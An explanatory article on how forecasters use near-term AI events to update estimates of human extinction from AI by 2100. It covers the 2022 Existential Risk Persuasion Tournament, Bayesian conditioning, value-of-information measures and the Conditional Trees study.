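# Using near-term forecasts of AI progress to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100

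## Why look to near-term AI events to judge the risk of extinction by 2100?

Forecasts of AI extinction risk are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause the death of all, or almost all, humans by some date, usually 2100. Published estimates range from a tiny fraction of one per cent to above 30%, and nobody can check them for decades. Researchers, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, have therefore tried using events that could happen within a few years, such as an AI system reaching a certain capability, an accident, or a government decision. They ask people how each event would change their estimate for 2100, then see whether the event happens.

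### A forecast that nobody can score

Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, so after a few hundred days anyone can check whether rain fell on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way, even by waiting until 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) gives the example of two people who put the risk from AI at 3% and 0.4%. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, that outcome will have been only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate (99.6% against 97%), which is almost no evidence about who was right. If AI does cause extinction, few or no people will be left to compare the forecasts.

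Counting past cases also leaves the risk very uncertain. Humanity has never gone extinct before, so analysts have to use other kinds of cases. Freitas-Groff (2023) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, by assembling "reference classes", groups of past cases that resemble AGI's arrival in some respect. Depending on how one interprets and combines these classes, the starting probability of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That is enough reason to take the risk seriously, and most of the classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%, but they establish little else.

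The lack of a record also seems to lead to disagreement. Astral Codex Ten observes that specialists and generalists gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, where there are data to extrapolate. They disagreed about things that had never happened: global nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and AI.

Some critics conclude that estimates of the risk are not worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe them as speculation made to look respectable by pseudo-quantification. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued the opposite in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter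 but rarely say how big, and that a written number lets others see their starting point, much as economists have surveyed expectations of inflation since the 1960s. Karger also conceded that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone can refuse to treat "3% by 2100" as a measurement and still want to know what would make the forecaster say 6%.

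### Extinction and its neighbours

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the long-run question, often written U, as whether the world's population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate (direct) cause. Some people could survive such an event, but the bar is still extremely high, and forecasters who gave low probabilities relied heavily on this. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of civilisation, so an AI would have to seek them out. Others replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, for example by lowering atmospheric oxygen to stop metals corroding.

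*Existential catastrophe* is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could also happen through a permanent tyranny. For a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it more precisely, as either extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion. This definition excludes a permanent tyranny over a large population, which Ord's includes.

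In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over the world's important resources and decisions against people's wishes. Billions of people might survive a takeover, and people who used an AI to build a weapon might cause extinction without one. The probabilities of the two outcomes can differ widely. Using the same reference classes, Freitas-Groff estimated a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and 5% to 60% for AGI control over the resources humans now hold.

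In the institute's studies, a *global catastrophe* is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people at today's population, but still far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same threshold, but other sources use different ones. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, cites a proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would each qualify. The 272 experts in that study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach this threshold by 2030. Comparing that figure with an extinction estimate would make it seem that concern had risen sharply, when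 most of the difference comes from the definition.

### What forecasters thought in 2022

The largest systematic attempt to estimate U is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either *superforecasters* or *domain experts*. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions that close within about two years. Domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or biology, as shown by publications and work history, rather than for their forecasting record. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, exchanged written arguments in teams, and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion.

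The organisers could not reward participants for accuracy about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the prize went to those who predicted these answers best. This method gives feedback in days instead of decades, but it rewards knowing what other people think.

Hadshar, in a summary written jointly with the institute, gives the median forecasts (the median is the middle answer when one lines them all up):

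| Group | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 | AI global catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI domain experts (29 on extinction, 30 on catastrophe) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| Top fifth of AI experts on reciprocal scoring (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

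The tournament's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, a gap of about eight times. Other figures from the same tournament are easy to confuse with these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) leads with 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are for extinction from any cause, and the 6% covers experts in every field. (Karger at one point quotes them as the AI figures in the 2024 interview.) Among a smaller group who answered a survey after the tournament, the medians for AI extinction by 2100 had been 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters.

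There are several reasons to be cautious about these medians. The participants who best predicted their peers' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not mean that better judges worry less. Superforecasters' advantage at this task, called reciprocal scoring, came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have debated one another for years. The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers on extinction by six orders of magnitude.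 The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, though nobody had tested this. Everyone gave their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the table only shows opinion in 2022.

Estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%, while Fodor put it at 0.0005%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

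Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither camp in the tournament had materially changed the other's views. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short. This second finding matters for any plan to settle the question with near-term events. If two people have similar expectations for 2030, the events of that year can distinguish between their views only where the two would draw different lessons from those events.

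### Turning a distant question into a near one

An *indicator* is a nearer event whose occurrence, or failure to occur, would change someone's probability for the long-run question. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from climate change. Anybody trying to predict whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100 would like to know the average global temperature in 2040, even though it would not settle the question.

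"Will it be much hotter in 2040?" doesn't work as a forecasting question because two people can read the same thermometer and disagree about "much". *Operationalisation* means replacing a vague question with an exact one, such as "Will the average surface temperature for 2040, in one named dataset, exceed the late nineteenth-century average by more than 2°C?" *Resolution* means settling the question as yes or no, which someone does in early 2041 by looking up the figure. Temperature is a cause of the harm in question, but an indicator can also be a symptom, and participants in *Conditional Trees* could choose either.

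Progress in AI is harder to turn into precise forecasting questions. For example, "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models) can't be judged until someone defines "major". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also lists a trade-off first among the difficulties: questions that resolve quickly and by strict criteria tend to have a debatable connection with extinction, while questions that plainly matter take decades to resolve. The paper proposes using a cluster of early-warning indicators, each with its own link to extinction and as little overlap with the others as possible.

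### Three uses of a near-term forecast

People who say near-term forecasts can inform us about 2100 may mean any of three things, each requiring a different assumption. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. Anna thinks the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3% if a certain alarming AI event happens by 2030 and 1% if it does not. She gives the event a 20% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%.

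She can *learn from the event*. If it happens, she raises her estimate of the risk to 3%; if 2030 passes without it, she lowers her estimate to 1%. This only helps if both conditional estimates are sound and she adopts the one that applies once the outcome is known.

Anna can also *learn from a changed forecast*, before anything has happened. If new evidence persuades her in 2028 that the event is 60% likely, her long-run estimate rises to 2.2%. Karger and colleagues planned for this in their 2022 design, in which researchers would keep updating the indicators and track changes in their likelihoods. This gives earlier notice, but it works only if whatever made the event more likely doesn't change her estimates of the risk with the event (3%) and without it (1%). Suppose the event is "a developer reports a serious incident", and its probability has risen because a new law compels developers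 to report. Anna should not raise her long-run estimate then, because she has only learned about the law.

The remaining use is to judge the forecasters. Ben gave the same event a 70% chance, and he puts extinction at 20% if it happens and 10% if it does not, which makes 17% overall. An onlooker who trusts Anna and Ben equally starts at 9.2%, the average of their estimates. If the event happens and each of them updates, the average rises to 11.5%. But Ben had thought the event three and a half times as likely as Anna did, and if the onlooker shifts trust towards him in that proportion, the estimate becomes about 16%. Of the total rise of about seven points, a little over two come from Anna's and Ben's own updates, and nearly five from the onlooker trusting Ben more.

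That verdict rests on the belief that people who forecast 2030 accurately will also forecast 2100 accurately. In 2022, Karger and colleagues hoped that success with early indicators would carry over to long-run risks, especially once it was known who had got the early questions right, but they admitted that no one knew how fast the link would fade. Two later reports from the Forecasting Research Institute address this link. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) covers a debate between a group that put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a group that put it at 0.12%. It leaves open how much more we should trust someone's forecast for 2100 if they are right about 2030. The first evidence is discouraging. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no correlation between short-run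 accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk when 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved.

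## How does a near-term event change a long-run probability?

A few lines of probability arithmetic show how an event, or a changed forecast of it, should change an estimate of long-run risk. The arithmetic can't establish how high the risk is, but it does limit which estimates a person can consistently hold. If someone says how likely an event is and how high they would put the risk if it happened, those two estimates limit what their overall estimate can be.

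### Splitting the estimate in two

Suppose Clara puts the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%. Her indicator is that some AI system passes a certain test of dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. She thinks this is 20% likely, and if it happened she would put extinction at 3%. (All of Clara's numbers are invented.)

Extinction could come in a future where a system passes the test or in one where none does, so her overall probability, like Anna's earlier, is the sum of two parts:

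P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

Here U is extinction, c is the event, and the upright bar means "given that". Clara's three estimates determine the remaining quantity, the probability of extinction without the event. Futures with the event contribute 3% × 20% = 0.6 percentage points of risk. Her total is 1 point, so the other 0.4 must come from futures without the event. Those have a probability of 80%, and 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If no system has passed by the end of 2030, Clara should put the probability of extinction at 0.5%.

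Clara can picture 10,000 equally likely futures. The event happens in 2,000 of them, and 60 of those end in extinction. Of the other 8,000, 40 end in extinction. Once a system passes the test, Clara rules out those 8,000 futures, and her probability of extinction becomes 60 in 2,000, or 3%. Philosophers call this conditionalisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as one of the two core rules of Bayesian reasoning (the other is that a person's probabilities must add up properly).

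The rule assumes that Clara learns only whether the event happened. By 2031 she will have learned much more, so we shouldn't expect her estimate to be exactly 3%. Her 3% is an average over all the ways a system might pass the test, some much more alarming than others.

The same futures also give the likelihood ratio. A system passes the test in 60 of the 100 futures that end in extinction (60%) and in 1,940 of the 9,900 that don't (19.6%). A pass is therefore about 3.1 times as probable in a future that ends in extinction as in one that doesn't. Multiplying Clara's starting odds of 1 to 99 by 3.1 gives about 3 to 97, which is 3% again.

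Clara's relative risk is 3% divided by 1%, or 3, which is almost the same as her likelihood ratio of 3.1. The two are close only when the risk is low. Someone who starts at 50% and sees evidence with the same likelihood ratio goes to about 75%, a relative risk of only 1.5. A worried person can therefore report a much smaller relative risk than a sceptic even when both give the evidence the same likelihood ratio.

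In their surveys, McCaslin and colleagues asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). P(U|not c) is calculated from these three, so a mistake in any of them affects it. If Clara had given 4.5% instead of 3% for P(U|c), perhaps because the event sounded frightening, her P(U|not c) would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.125%.

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be bad estimates. The equation would allow Clara to start at 0.001% or at 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a long dispute over whether a starting probability must meet any requirement beyond consistency. "Subjective" Bayesians accept any consistent starting point, while "objective" Bayesians want further rules.

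### How far one event can raise the risk

Neither part of the sum can be negative, so P(U|c) × P(c) can never be more than P(U). Dividing by P(c) gives a ceiling:

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) ÷ P(c)

For Clara this is 1% ÷ 20% = 5%. She would reach it only if she thought extinction impossible unless a system passed the test by 2030. The ceiling falls quickly as an event becomes more likely:

| Probability of the event | Largest possible relative risk | Highest possible estimate for someone starting at 1% |
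|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25% |

An event that Clara already expects with 50% probability can at most double her estimate of extinction risk. If she says that she fully expects the event and that it would raise her estimate tenfold, she contradicts herself. People do give such answers, and the survey that McCaslin and colleagues used checked each response against this limit and asked respondents to revise any that exceeded it.

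If c does not occur, the estimate can rise to at most P(U) ÷ P(not c), so the more likely c seemed, the more its absence can raise the estimate. If Clara is 90% confident that something reassuring will happen by 2030, such as a breakthrough in AI safety, its failure to happen could raise her estimate as much as tenfold. Someone who expects things to go well may therefore have the most reason for alarm when an expected success doesn't happen.

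Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues more generally, in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will ever rise x-fold. Someone at 1% should think there is less than a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. This limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in five million and later thought even that too generous. Anyone at one in five million must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that would raise their estimate above 0.2%.

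Forecasters can also use the ceiling to check a published estimate. Carlsmith had once put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability of the relevant kind of advanced, goal-directed system existing by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, the highest probability of catastrophe he could consistently expect to hold once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected that his estimate would then be a good deal higher, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

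### When the event does not happen

Clara has an 80% chance of not seeing the event by the end of 2030. She should then lower her estimate of extinction risk, not just leave it unchanged, because extinction is rarer among the futures without the event. The likelihood ratio for non-occurrence is 40% divided by 80.4%, or about 0.5, which roughly halves her estimate.

Clara has a 20% chance of raising her estimate by 2 points and an 80% chance of lowering it by half a point. These balance because multiplying each chance by the size of its change gives 0.4 points. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general rule that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction is offset by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. If Clara found that she expected her estimate in 2031 to average more than 1%, she should already have raised it today.

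The *direction* of an update can still be predictable. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist when he was writing, will be "scary smart". This person puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 42%. They should therefore expect an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points. It is rational to think you will probably become more worried, as long as the less likely fall in worry would be large enough to balance the likely rise.

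Carlsmith's worry is about people whose stated conditional estimates don't match what they would feel on the day. Suppose someone says they would be at 20% after a scary GPT-6, but in fact they would be at 50%. They could agree now to sell, for $30 if that model arrives, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives they value the ticket at $50 and must hand it over for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, of course, but the inconsistency is real.)

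Repeated swings are also suspicious. A commenter on the essay calculated that an estimate of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and an estimate of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of rising and falling this way ten times is therefore under 0.5%. A forecaster whose estimate swings this much is probably responding to mood or headlines.

Each year without the event should lower Clara's estimate a little, so she needn't wait until the end of 2030 to revise it. Suppose half of the event's 20% chance lay in the first half of the period, and that half has ended without a pass. The event now has about an 11% chance. If an early pass and a late one would be equally alarming, her estimate should be down to 0.78%.

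### When only the forecast changes

Often the evidence doesn't settle whether the event will happen. Clara might read in 2028 that several systems have come close to passing the test, and raise her probability for the event from 20% to 50%. Conditionalisation can't handle this, because it requires something to become certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the extension that is now standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with his example of a gambler who knows that a racehorse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. When she sees a very cloudy sky, she thinks mud is more likely, though far from certain, and so she thinks a win is more likely too. Her opinions about how the horse would run in mud and on dry ground don't change.

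Clara can do the same. She keeps her 3% and 0.5% and puts the new probability of the event into the original equation:

P(U) = 3% × 50% + 0.5% × 50% = 1.75%

The change in her long-run estimate equals the change in P(c) times the difference between her two conditional estimates. That difference is 2.5 percentage points, so each 10-point increase in P(c) raises her estimate of extinction risk by 0.25 points.

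If a system then passes the test, Clara's estimate still rises to 3%. Multiplying her current 1.75% by her old relative risk of 3 would give 5.25%, which is too high because the 1.75% already includes part of the update. Her relative risk is now 3 ÷ 1.75, or about 1.7. A relative risk applies to the baseline the forecaster had when giving it, so applying a published multiple to a newer baseline will count some of the evidence twice.

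Anna's proviso that the news must not change either conditional estimate still applies. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) calls this condition "Rigidity" and notes that Jeffrey himself denied that it holds generally. For AI, it will often fail because the news will raise or lower the conditional estimates.

It fails when the indicator has become easier to trigger, as happened with the law that required developers to report incidents. Suppose the organisers of Clara's test lower the pass mark, and the event becomes 50% likely for that reason alone. She had already assigned a 0.5% risk to the extra futures in which a system now passes. Including them lowers P(U|c) to 1.5%, and the total is 1.5% × 50% + 0.5% × 50% = 1%, so her long-run estimate shouldn't change.

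It also fails when the news changes the probability of extinction for reasons other than the event itself. The event may have become more likely because AI research as a whole has sped up, which could raise the risk of extinction whether or not any system passes the test by 2030. If Clara now puts the risk at 4% with the event and 1% without it, her new estimate is 2.5%, well above 1.75%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a subtler case from the philosopher Weisberg. Someone glances at a jelly bean, sees that it looks red, and becomes more confident that it is red. They then learn that the lighting was tricky, and should become less confident again. Jeffrey's rule can't produce this second step, because tricky lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour before the glance and the rule preserves that independence. A forecaster can meet the same problem. Suppose Clara raised P(c)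 because a system did well on a practice version of the test, then found out that the answers had leaked into its training data. To undo the update, she has to know what caused it, which a record of her percentages alone won't show.

### Several indicators at once

Clara might have a second indicator, d, with the same probabilities as the first. She thinks d is 20% likely, and if it happens, she would put the probability of extinction at 3%. What probability of extinction should she assign if both indicators happen?

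The answer depends on how the two events are related. If d is the first test under another name, it adds no information and she stays at 3%. If the two are independent once we know whether extinction will happen, she can multiply their likelihood ratios, which brings her to about 8.7%. Most pairs will fall somewhere between, so she needs to work out the second likelihood ratio given that the first event has happened. Suppose that, after a pass on the first test, the second event has a 90% chance in the futures that end in extinction and a 70% chance in the others. The second likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and she ends at 3.8%.

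AI indicators are likely to overlap heavily, because faster progress makes many of them more likely together, so multiplying their relative risks can overstate their combined effect. The superforecasters surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues considered one event in which experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, and another in which AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively. Rated separately, the events had average relative risks for AI extinction of 1.9 and 23.2, which multiply to 44. In a later survey, the group put the risk of AI extinction at 0.94% and the chance of both events happening at 2.82%, and said their estimate would rise to 6.21% if both did, a relative risk of 6.6. Multiplying the separate relative risks would have raised it to 41%, which is both too high and incoherent. The risk given both events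 can't exceed 0.94 ÷ 2.82, or 33%, because extinction together with both events can't be more likely than extinction overall.

Including two more events, with individual ratings of 13.4 and 2.4, brings the product of all four to about 1,400, but the superforecasters' answer for all four together was 10.7. Part of this gap comes from differences between the surveys rather than dependence between the events. Two of the respondents had raised their baseline between the surveys, and the researchers averaged individual ratios in the first survey but took a ratio of averages in the second, which gives one extreme respondent less influence. No reasonable correction for these differences would make the product a good estimate of the events' combined effect.

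The safe method is to ask about combinations directly, as the later survey did. Four yes-or-no events make sixteen possible combinations. Each respondent estimated the probability of every combination, with the total fixed at 100%, and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. This takes much more work as events are added, since ten would make 1,024 combinations. People will also disagree about which indicators overlap. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and finds two questions about government redundant, while someone who judges each crisis separately thinks both are essential.

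### How much Clara expects to learn

Value of information (VOI) measures how much Clara expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. It accounts for both how likely the event is and how much her estimate would change, whether or not it happens. An indicator is therefore of little use if the event is almost impossible, even when the relative risk is large, or if the event is likely but would not change her estimate.

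McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of each update with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question, a move from an old probability q to a new probability p has the size

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

One can read this as a gain in score. Imagine that forecasters earn the logarithm of whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. If p is the right probability, the divergence is how much better, on average, someone does by reporting p than by sticking to q. VOI is the average over both answers:

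VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

With base-2 logarithms, Clara's move from 1% to 3% measures 0.0190 bits and her move from 1% to 0.5% measures 0.0022 bits. Her VOI is 0.2 × 0.0190 + 0.8 × 0.0022, or about 0.0056 bits.

That number means little alone, so the researchers divide it by the most that Clara could possibly learn, which is what she would get from an oracle who told her whether extinction will happen. She has a 1% chance of hearing yes, a huge surprise worth 6.64 bits, and a 99% chance of hearing no, which is worth 0.0145. The average is 0.0808 bits. Clara's indicator therefore has about 7% of the maximum VOI. (The base of the logarithm cancels out of the percentage, though not out of the raw figure. Molly publishes code that uses base 10 but labels the result as bits, so its raw values are about 0.3 times these.)

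Seven per cent is fairly good for a risk this low. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues treat 5–10% as typical of the better indicators they found for 2030. They illustrate the range with two invented people. One puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 1%, and would raise it to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened. The other starts at 25%, and would lower it to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened. The formula gives about 9% for the first person and 5% for the second, although the second changes their estimate by far more percentage points.

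An event with a 50% chance of happening can't be very informative for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1%. Even if Clara thought extinction impossible without the event, her estimate would only rise to 2% if it happened or fall to zero if it didn't, and the event would have about 12% of the maximum value of information (VOI). An event with a 2% chance that also had to happen before any extinction would have 75%. The rarer event is more informative because it would seldom happen in futures where humanity survives.

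One superforecaster surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues held such a view, giving an event only a 0.5% chance but saying it would raise their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula, that is about 25% of the maximum, more than three times Clara's figure. In this respondent's forecast, the event happens in half of the futures with extinction and in fewer than one in 200 of those without. In Clara's, it happens in 60% of the futures with extinction but also in nearly 20% of those without, so it would usually be a false alarm.

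More than nine-tenths of the 25% comes from the branch with a 0.5% chance. The event will almost certainly not happen, and the respondent will then move from 0.1% to 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for very unlikely events that would cause a large update, and they looked instead for indicators with a large expected update. The respondent's answer shows that a red flag can also score highly on expected information if the update is big enough. But that score depends heavily on estimating a tiny probability accurately. If the true chance of the event is 0.05% rather than 0.5%, most of the value disappears.

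Dividing by the maximum also changes the ranking. In raw bits, Clara's indicator has about twice the VOI of the respondent's. McCaslin and colleagues prefer the percentage because a person with a very low estimate has little uncertainty to remove, so all of that person's questions would score near zero on the raw measure. The percentage is a sensible choice for finding out what would change somebody's mind, but averaging it across people can give a sceptic's move of a twentieth of a point as much weight as a worried person's move of ten points.

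Both measures assume that the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, but Molly and the Forecasting Research Institute handle inconsistencies differently. In Molly's example, an expert starts at 10%, thinks through one related event, and gives conditional estimates that imply 13%. In its survey, the institute would ask the expert to revise the numbers if they exceeded the ceiling. In her version of the formula, Molly keeps the mismatch and counts it as information, because she reasons that a question must be informative if merely considering it changes someone's mind. She seems right about the value of the exercise, but the resulting score no longer measures only the information that the event itself would add.

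### Whether two people would move closer

An indicator can be informative to two people without changing how much they disagree. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected change in their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues define disagreement as what each person would gain, in the same units, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. They calculate it for the two people's current estimates, for their estimates if the indicator resolves yes, and for their estimates if it resolves no. VOD is the current disagreement minus the average of the two later disagreements.

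Daniel, a more worried forecaster than Clara, puts extinction at 10%. He thinks the event is 50% likely and would go to 12% if it happened and 8% if it didn't. Their disagreement today is 0.311 bits. It would fall to 0.193 bits if the event happened, with Clara at 3% and Daniel at 12%, and to 0.308 bits if it didn't, with Clara at 0.5% and Daniel at 8%. Averaging these two figures requires a single probability for the event, but Clara says 20% and Daniel says 50%. The researchers use the geometric mean of the odds, which combines 1 to 4 and 1 to 1 into 1 to 2, or a probability of one-third. The expected disagreement is then 0.270 bits, so VOD is about 0.04 bits, and learning whether the event happened should remove about 13% of their disagreement.

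After a yes, Daniel's and Clara's estimates would still be 9 percentage points apart, as they are today. The measured disagreement would fall because the measure is sensitive to ratios, and Daniel's estimate would be four times Clara's instead of ten times. Someone who cares about the gap in points could fairly say that a yes had not reduced the disagreement.

VOD can also be negative. If Daniel thought the event irrelevant and stayed at 10% either way, Clara's likely fall to 0.5% would move her further from him, and their expected disagreement would grow by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues call an indicator that is expected to increase disagreement a divergent crux, and one that is expected to reduce it a convergent crux. VOI alone can't be used to tell them apart, because it is calculated for one person at a time.

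### Information and decisions

Economists usually define the value of information as how much better a decision would turn out if one knew the answer first. The VOI in these studies doesn't involve a decision, so a question can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

Suppose a government shares Clara's estimates and can buy a safeguard that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of extinction. If the government counts extinction as a loss of 100 units, the safeguard is worth 0.5 units at today's 1% risk, so the government doesn't buy it. At 3%, the safeguard would be worth 1.5 units, so the government would buy it and gain 0.5 units. Knowing the test result in advance has a 20% chance of producing that gain, so it is worth 0.1 units on average. If the government instead counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 units, the safeguard is worth buying at 3%, 1% and 0.5%, so knowing the result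 can't change the decision and has no value to the government. The indicator has 7% of the maximum VOI in both cases.

If the safeguard takes five years to build, an answer at the end of 2030 may come too late to use, even if Clara learns a lot from it. But an indicator with a small VOI may be very useful to a government whose estimate is close to the level at which it would act.

A high relative risk also doesn't show that preventing the event would make anyone safer, because the event may be only a symptom. Clara's test is plainly a symptom, since a system has the dangerous abilities whether or not anyone tests for them. Banning the test would ensure that no system passed it, but would leave the risk unchanged or make it worse. Finding out what would reduce the risk requires asking about the policies themselves. McCaslin and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, in which experts and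 skilled forecasters predict how much each policy would lower the risk and what it would cost.

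## Which events did experts and forecasters say would change their estimates?

Between 2022 and 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and by how much. Their study, *Conditional Trees*, is the fullest attempt so far to connect nearer-term events to that outcome. Most of the changes respondents described were small, but a few people reported much larger ones, and their answers largely determined which events ranked highest.

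### From interviews to questions

The researchers began by interviewing 24 people for about an hour each. They wanted a range of views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how high the risk was. But they found experts through their funders and their own contacts, and most of these experts thought the risk was high. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. To better represent the low-risk view, the team added three superforecasters who all put the risk below 10%.

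Each interviewee gave a starting probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. After brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate, or combined several, and said what their probability would be if it happened. They did the same for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070. If someone's starting estimate was very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it instead. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

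On average, people proposed events that would have multiplied their own estimates by 1.89. Interviewers noticed that people preferred dramatic, improbable events to more likely but duller ones, and suspected that their interviewing technique had encouraged this. They also regretted not asking how likely each event was.

Most of these ideas were too vague to resolve, so a team of writers turned them into 75 forecasting questions, although they never finished the criteria for some. The writers tried to keep the interviewee's meaning, but they also loosened or removed conditions that would have made the answer almost certain, which sometimes changed the idea considerably. For example, one expert proposed a *warning shot*, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of global catastrophe, that people could learn from. AI would lock large numbers of people out of some important part of life,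 and society would respond badly. The finished question, on "administrative disempowerment", has five detailed criteria for the lockout but none for society's response. It also doesn't require the AI to act against its operators' wishes, so it would resolve "yes" if a government deliberately used AI to keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

### Cutting 75 questions to a handful

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Five colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts' views well did the same in the experts' place.

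The stand-ins predicted the real experts' ratings poorly, and for the 2030 questions the two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated. To check the screening, the team had also kept one question picked at random from those that both groups ranked in the bottom half. It was about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, and the experts rated it the second most informative of the 2030 questions. There may well be better indicators among the sixty or so questions that the team didn't examine further.

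Eleven of the 75 questions advanced to the main survey, along with two popular questions from forecasting websites. The team later brought back two questions that the screening had eliminated. One of them, about AI killing a million people and the world responding ineffectively, received the highest score from the superforecasters. This is probably because the screening ranked questions by the median response, while the main survey used the mean, which rises when even one person finds a question extremely informative.

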